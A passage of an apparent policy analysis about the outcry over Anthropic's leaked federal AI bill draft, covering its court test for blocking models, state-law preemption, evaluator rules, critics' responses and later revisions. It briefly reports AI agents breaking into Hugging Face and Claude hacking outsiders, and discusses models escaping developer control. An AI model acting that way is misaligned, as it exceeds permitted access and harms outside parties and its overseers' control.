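| State laws | No override without a very strong federal standard, by the company's account | Overrides state laws on frontier AI; leaves others, such as child safety laws | Similar, but also stops states from suspending a model over catastrophic risk |
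| Security, escaped models and automated research | Strong security rules; tests for loss of control and automated research | Less developed than in the draft | More detailed than in the FRONTIER Act |

The draft would have let AI companies pay their own evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the results. A company could have obeyed that rule and still hired the evaluator that had been most lenient with other companies. Charlie Bullock of LawAI warned that without standards for evaluators, they would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Massachusetts bill that Anthropic supports has the same payment condition, but it also requires the attorney general to set such standards.

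The rules for blocking a model drew the most anger. To stop a release, Commerce would have to show a judge that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing over $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, writes that the judge would not have to defer to Commerce or the evaluators, but would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, objected that the draft did not require the judge to consider the harm from leaving the model in use. He said the draft made him "viscerally angry".

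Anthropic took its figures of 50 people and $1 billion from California's SB 53, which uses them to define the dangers a company must plan for and report on. The draft would have used them to decide when the government could act. This difference matters a great deal for unlikely disasters. Suppose evaluators believed a model had a 1 percent chance of helping someone kill 100,000 people over the next few years. The expected toll would be 1,000 deaths, twenty times the number in the draft, but a judge could reasonably find that the attack was not imminent.

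The test probably would not have covered the incidents that worried legislators that summer either. In July, OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Neither that break-in nor the other incidents companies had disclosed seems to have killed anyone or caused $1 billion in damage.

Like the FRONTIER Act, Anthropic's draft would have overridden the frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois. But it would also have kept state legislatures and courts from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, which the act would not have done. Politico reported that the draft barred every other federal agency and official from doing so too. Calvin concluded that the draft would probably make it harder than it already was to get a court order against a dangerous model.

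The draft also gave Commerce no power to set or update standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. Because it overrode state laws, advocates would have had to return to Congress for almost every improvement. Nat Purser of AVERI, an institute that works on AI auditing, said a law that replaced many state safety laws should at least be able to change over time. Hashim found the omission indefensible because Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help as early as 2027.

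But Hashim also praised the draft's rules on companies' security and its provisions for handling models that escape containment or automate AI research. The draft would also have required companies to protect whistleblowers, an issue on which Americans for Responsible Innovation had criticized the FRONTIER Act. If legislators had added only these parts to the FRONTIER Act, advocates would have had little reason to complain.

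### Why would Anthropic want a judge to decide?

Anthropic had good reason to fear the government's power to stop a model. That summer, the Trump administration had imposed export controls that shut down two of Anthropic's most advanced models, after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls". A judge could protect a company from officials who wanted to punish it for political reasons.

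Hashim accepted that this experience had influenced the draft but thought Anthropic had put its business ahead of safety. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI risk, thought the company feared rules against itself more than a government unable to enforce rules on anyone.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, defended the draft within a few days in a statement reproduced in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026). He said that congressional offices had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, that Anthropic had shared the text with only a few of them, and that it did not include everything the company wanted. He compared the court procedure to existing ones for urgent workplace and chemical hazards. He also agreed that the legal test shouldn't be so strict that the government could never use its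 power.

Mowshowitz replied that the comparison failed because the harm from a workplace accident is limited, while the harm from losing control of an AI system might not be. He preferred to let officials stop a model first and let the company challenge the order quickly in court. That would still protect the company from abuse, although the company could lose weeks of sales to a bad order. Anthropic's draft would have made the public bear any harm from delay instead. Mowshowitz's version seems better for a danger that may be impossible to undo, provided the court acts quickly.

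Cimino also promised to revise the draft's language on state laws, which he called "not precise enough" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The new version would make clearer that states could still set standards for evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down its models. He said the thresholds probably deserved another look. But he noted that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass any AI law that did not limit regulation in some way, so a bill that left every state law alone might not pass.

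Mowshowitz was not reassured, because a company that circulates a bill shows legislators what it would accept, even if the text is only a starting point for discussion, as Cimino described it. Hacker and Pierson's work on the welfare state showed how much a company can gain by influencing which versions of a law a legislature considers. A legislator who wanted a weaker bill could now say that even Anthropic, the safety-minded company, thought the FRONTIER Act went too far.

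### Amodei's list of sacrifices

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes nine reasons to doubt Anthropic that Calvin listed after criticizing the draft. Some concerned the company's rapid growth, including deals for $500 billion of computing power. Others concerned its safety policy, which no longer included a promise to slow down or stop on its own if it could not show that the risks were under control. Calvin also cited a letter to Congress in which Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. The company later retreated from that letter.

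Amodei answered publicly and at length. He thanked Calvin for scrutinizing the company and accepted that it had made some mistakes, including in how it handled the draft. Then he listed actions from the past year that he said had cost Anthropic money or political support:

- It had supported SB 53 and other state laws when AI regulation was unpopular.
- It had put strict filters on biological questions and delayed the release of Mythos.
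- It had refused to sell to companies based in China and had supported export controls.
- It had clashed with the Department of War.
- It had contributed 5 percent of its stock to a public benefit fund.

He thought these outweighed Calvin's list. He also defended the company's growth as part of its strategy, arguing that it could raise industry standards only if it was one of the leaders.

The list is good evidence that Anthropic sometimes gives up money for safety. Mowshowitz agreed that the costs were substantial, though he thought other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. But the list doesn't show that the draft was a good bill. A company can sincerely worry about AI and still want a law that leaves most decisions to the company, because it trusts its own judgment more than the government's.

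For the same reason, proving that AI companies' warnings are sincere would not settle the dispute. The day before the leak, Alexander (2026) argued in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* that the warnings could not be a scheme to raise share prices or capture regulators, since the companies' leaders had been giving them before they had companies. He also cited a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half thought there was at least a 10 percent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. This is a strong reply to people who think the danger is invented, but Calvin and Mowshowitz already believe it is serious and objected that the draft did not treat it that way.

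Merchant (2026), who writes about technology and labor, attacked the draft from outside the safety movement, calling it "a bad joke" in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*. A better draft would probably have satisfied Bullock or Purser, but not Merchant, who rejected the idea of letting AI companies write their own laws.

Anthropic's filing for its share offering, made public in late October, somewhat supports Amodei's claim that regulation is costly for the company. *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules* (Lansing, 2026) quotes its warning to investors that the rules Anthropic advocates could "otherwise slow our growth relative to competitors". But companies list almost every conceivable risk in such filings, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Lansing, a critic, concluded that Anthropic wanted to keep control of how the government regulates AI.

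### From calls for a slowdown to a statement against Anthropic

The draft looked worse because Anthropic's own leaders and staff had been asking for much more. In an open letter published on July 28, *Pacing the Frontier*, employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could deliberately slow automated AI development. Anthropic employed 533 of the 1,134 signers, and OpenAI employed 330. Amodei and Clark signed, as did OpenAI's chief scientist.

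In September, Amodei himself called for a slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call, according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (2026). Mowshowitz thought it a very bad sign that Anthropic was still offering Congress its much milder draft that month. Cimino said Amodei's ideas were so new that the company was still working out whether and how to turn them into policy. That is plausible for a waiting period between models, which hardly anyone had tried to write into law, but it doesn't explain the weak rules for evaluators, because the June essay had already called for government authorization and inspection.

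Some researchers had concluded that working with frontier developers was a mistake. Fortune (2026) reported in September that an Anthropic researcher had resigned and written that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". He thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks but were racing to build powerful AI first because they expected every rival to be less careful. On October 8, a week before the leak, Transformer published an interview in which Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner and one of the best-known scientists warning about AI, advised, "If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies". If many people followed this advice, Anthropic would have fewer employees who wanted strict rules, and the safety groups might have more.

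On November 18, a day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco, published the most organized attack, *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement contrasted Anthropic's warnings about self-improving AI with its race to build such AI first. It concluded that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused the company of using its reputation for safety to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation".

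Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that besides the draft, the Center for AI Safety objected to Anthropic's February decision to drop its promises to pause and to how the company had promoted self-improving AI to investors. The center had been making a similar argument for months. Its *AI Safety Newsletter #69* described a "vicious cycle" in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development leads companies to loosen their commitments further. The center would therefore probably have criticized Anthropic before the share offering even if Politico had never obtained the draft.

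The signers included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the law professors Lawrence Lessig and Laurence Tribe, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and several winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, counted about 430 signers by the evening of November 19. Five days later, the center's own newsletter reported more than 1,000.

Some signers wanted less regulation. Guillaume Verdon, for example, founded a movement that wants companies to build AI as fast as possible. Thomas Wolf's company, Hugging Face, shares AI models openly, and some signers had started AI companies. Both sides could accept the phrase "self-serving regulation", because a safety advocate could take it to mean that Anthropic's bill was too weak, while Verdon could take it to mean that Anthropic should not lobby for rules at all. The center's director, Dan Hendrycks, acknowledged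 that the signers "disagree on almost everything". The statement therefore shows broad distrust of Anthropic, but it is poor evidence of support for any particular law.

### Did the advocates split?

Advocates largely united against the draft itself. Staff at Encode, LawAI and AVERI criticized it, and the main accounts of the dispute mention no advocacy group that endorsed it. As in the bargaining example, existing state laws gave even moderate groups a reason to reject a weak federal replacement. Mowshowitz judged the draft was not clearly better than passing nothing.

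Advocates also had a stronger bill to compare the draft with. No advocacy group is known to have helped write Anthropic's draft, so nobody outside the company had a reason to defend it. In 2009, by contrast, the groups in the US Climate Action Partnership had to defend the companies' terms because they had helped write them. If Anthropic had first persuaded one respected group to accept its text, as Philip Morris did with the Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids, the reaction might have been much more divided.

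But the groups did not unite behind an alternative. They still disagreed about the FRONTIER Act, as they had before the leak, though they were not campaigning against one another.

The November statement showed a clearer difference over how to treat the company. On the day it appeared, the signers included leaders of PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which want to halt development of the most powerful AI. Leaders of ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also signed. Nobody from Encode, Secure AI Project, LawAI or AVERI was on the list that day, and neither were Calvin, Bullock, Mowshowitz, Hashim and Bengio.

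These absences don't prove that anyone declined to sign. Some of these people may have signed later or never been invited, and a journalist might avoid signing any statement. But the pattern makes sense, because Encode and Secure AI Project were trying to pass a Massachusetts bill that Anthropic also supported, which would have made it awkward to condemn the company outright. Groups that want AI development to stop had less to lose by condemning it, because Anthropic was never going to support their main demand.

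The advocates' coalition united against Anthropic on the federal draft but kept working with it in Massachusetts. Calvin could publicly call the draft dangerous while his organization and Anthropic both asked the state's negotiators for independent evaluations. Environmental groups had treated DuPont in much the same way.

### Did ties to Anthropic restrain its critics?

Anthropic and the safety movement share funders, staff and friendships, so critics have reason to ask whether safety groups go easy on the company. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021. Dustin Moskovitz also invested, and he and his wife are the main donors behind Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), which has funded many AI safety groups. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president,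 Daniela Amodei, Dario Amodei's sister.

Besides its donation to Public First Action, the company has given stock to the public benefit fund that Amodei mentioned. If the fund ever makes grants to groups that campaign on AI laws, it could become a more important tie between those groups and the company.

The most direct evidence of restraint concerns former employees. *What could be more topical on the EAF*, a discussion on an effective altruism forum, describes a critical post about Anthropic's severance agreements. According to the post, some agreements barred departing staff from criticizing the company or revealing that they had agreed not to. Anthropic backed down only after OpenAI faced public criticism for a similar practice. The agreements didn't cover advocacy groups, but advocates may have lost some of their best information because former staff know the most about a company's safety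 practices.

These ties did not prevent the attacks of October and November. Two leaders of the Future of Life Institute signed the statement despite Tallinn's investment. The Center for AI Safety, which organized the statement, had received money from Open Philanthropy. Several of the harshest comments on the draft came from people whose groups regularly supported the same bills as Anthropic.

It is harder to know whether the ties had held back earlier criticism, because people who keep quiet leave little evidence. Fortune noted in September that Anthropic had largely avoided the angry resignations OpenAI had suffered. Friendly ties or better conduct could explain this. The sudden change in October is some evidence that the ties did not have a strong effect, since the draft was new but the ties had not changed. A fairer test would compare criticism from groups with Anthropic's money to criticism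 from similar groups without it, but nobody seems to have done this.

### Did the outcry make Anthropic's proposals stricter?

Anthropic's proposals later became stricter. On November 30, six weeks after the leak, Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It outlined a law that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside AI companies, and let the government block risky training. A developer would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei still opposed a general pause.

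On December 7, Amodei went further on state laws, saying he wants federal law to serve mainly as a minimum that states may exceed, according to 凤凰网's *一边训练Claude，一边给AI“踩刹车* (2026), a Chinese news report with a translation of his post. He admitted that the October draft's preemption language was too broad and said the company should not have presented the text as if it were a complete bill. EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026) adds that he had not read the draft himself and thought his staff had gone beyond their task.

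The strongest evidence that the outcry influenced Anthropic is the company's change of position on preemption. Critics objected to part of the draft, the company promised within days to rewrite it, and its chief executive later rejected the broad version. Nothing in the June essay required him to treat federal law mainly as a floor. The company probably would not have changed its position so quickly without the complaints.

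The outcry probably had less influence on the waiting period. Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September, hundreds of his employees had signed the July letter, and AI agents had caused a series of incidents over the summer. He might well have published the November outline even if the draft had stayed private. The criticism may have made him more specific or led him to publish sooner, but the timing alone can't show this.

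All of these are still promises. If Amodei did not read the October draft, advocates can reasonably ask whether he will check what his lobbyists request next time. In his December post, he said Anthropic would support federal and state bills that matched its principles or try to amend the ones that did not. Advocates can judge the company by the amendments it seeks to the FRONTIER Act, especially on state laws and on who may block a model.

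### Or did it weaken a useful ally?

The November statement appeared while Massachusetts legislators were still negotiating the bill Anthropic supported. Opponents could now quote safety advocates who said the company's lobbying served its own interests. They could use the same quotation against almost any law Anthropic endorsed, including one that advocacy groups had written.

The statement could also discourage other companies from proposing rules. It said that Anthropic's rivals were racing to build superintelligence too, but it singled out Anthropic because of its claims about safety. A rival might conclude that it would attract less criticism by making no such claims and leaving its lobbying to trade associations. Hashim's criticism of the draft was less likely to discourage companies, because it identified provisions that Anthropic could fix. A company has less to gain from improving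 a bill that its critics will reject anyway.

On the other hand, keeping a distance from Anthropic may protect advocates. FTX's allies had no time to separate themselves from the company before it collapsed, which hurt their crypto bill. If one of Anthropic's models caused serious harm, groups that had criticized the company would be better placed to ask for strict rules.

There is little sign so far that the criticism drove Anthropic away. The company did not withdraw its support for the Massachusetts bill. In December, Amodei thanked the advocate he was answering, said they shared goals, and promised to be deeply involved in state and federal legislation over the coming months. The harm to Anthropic's usefulness as an ally is harder to measure, because a legislator who discounts its endorsement has no reason to say so.
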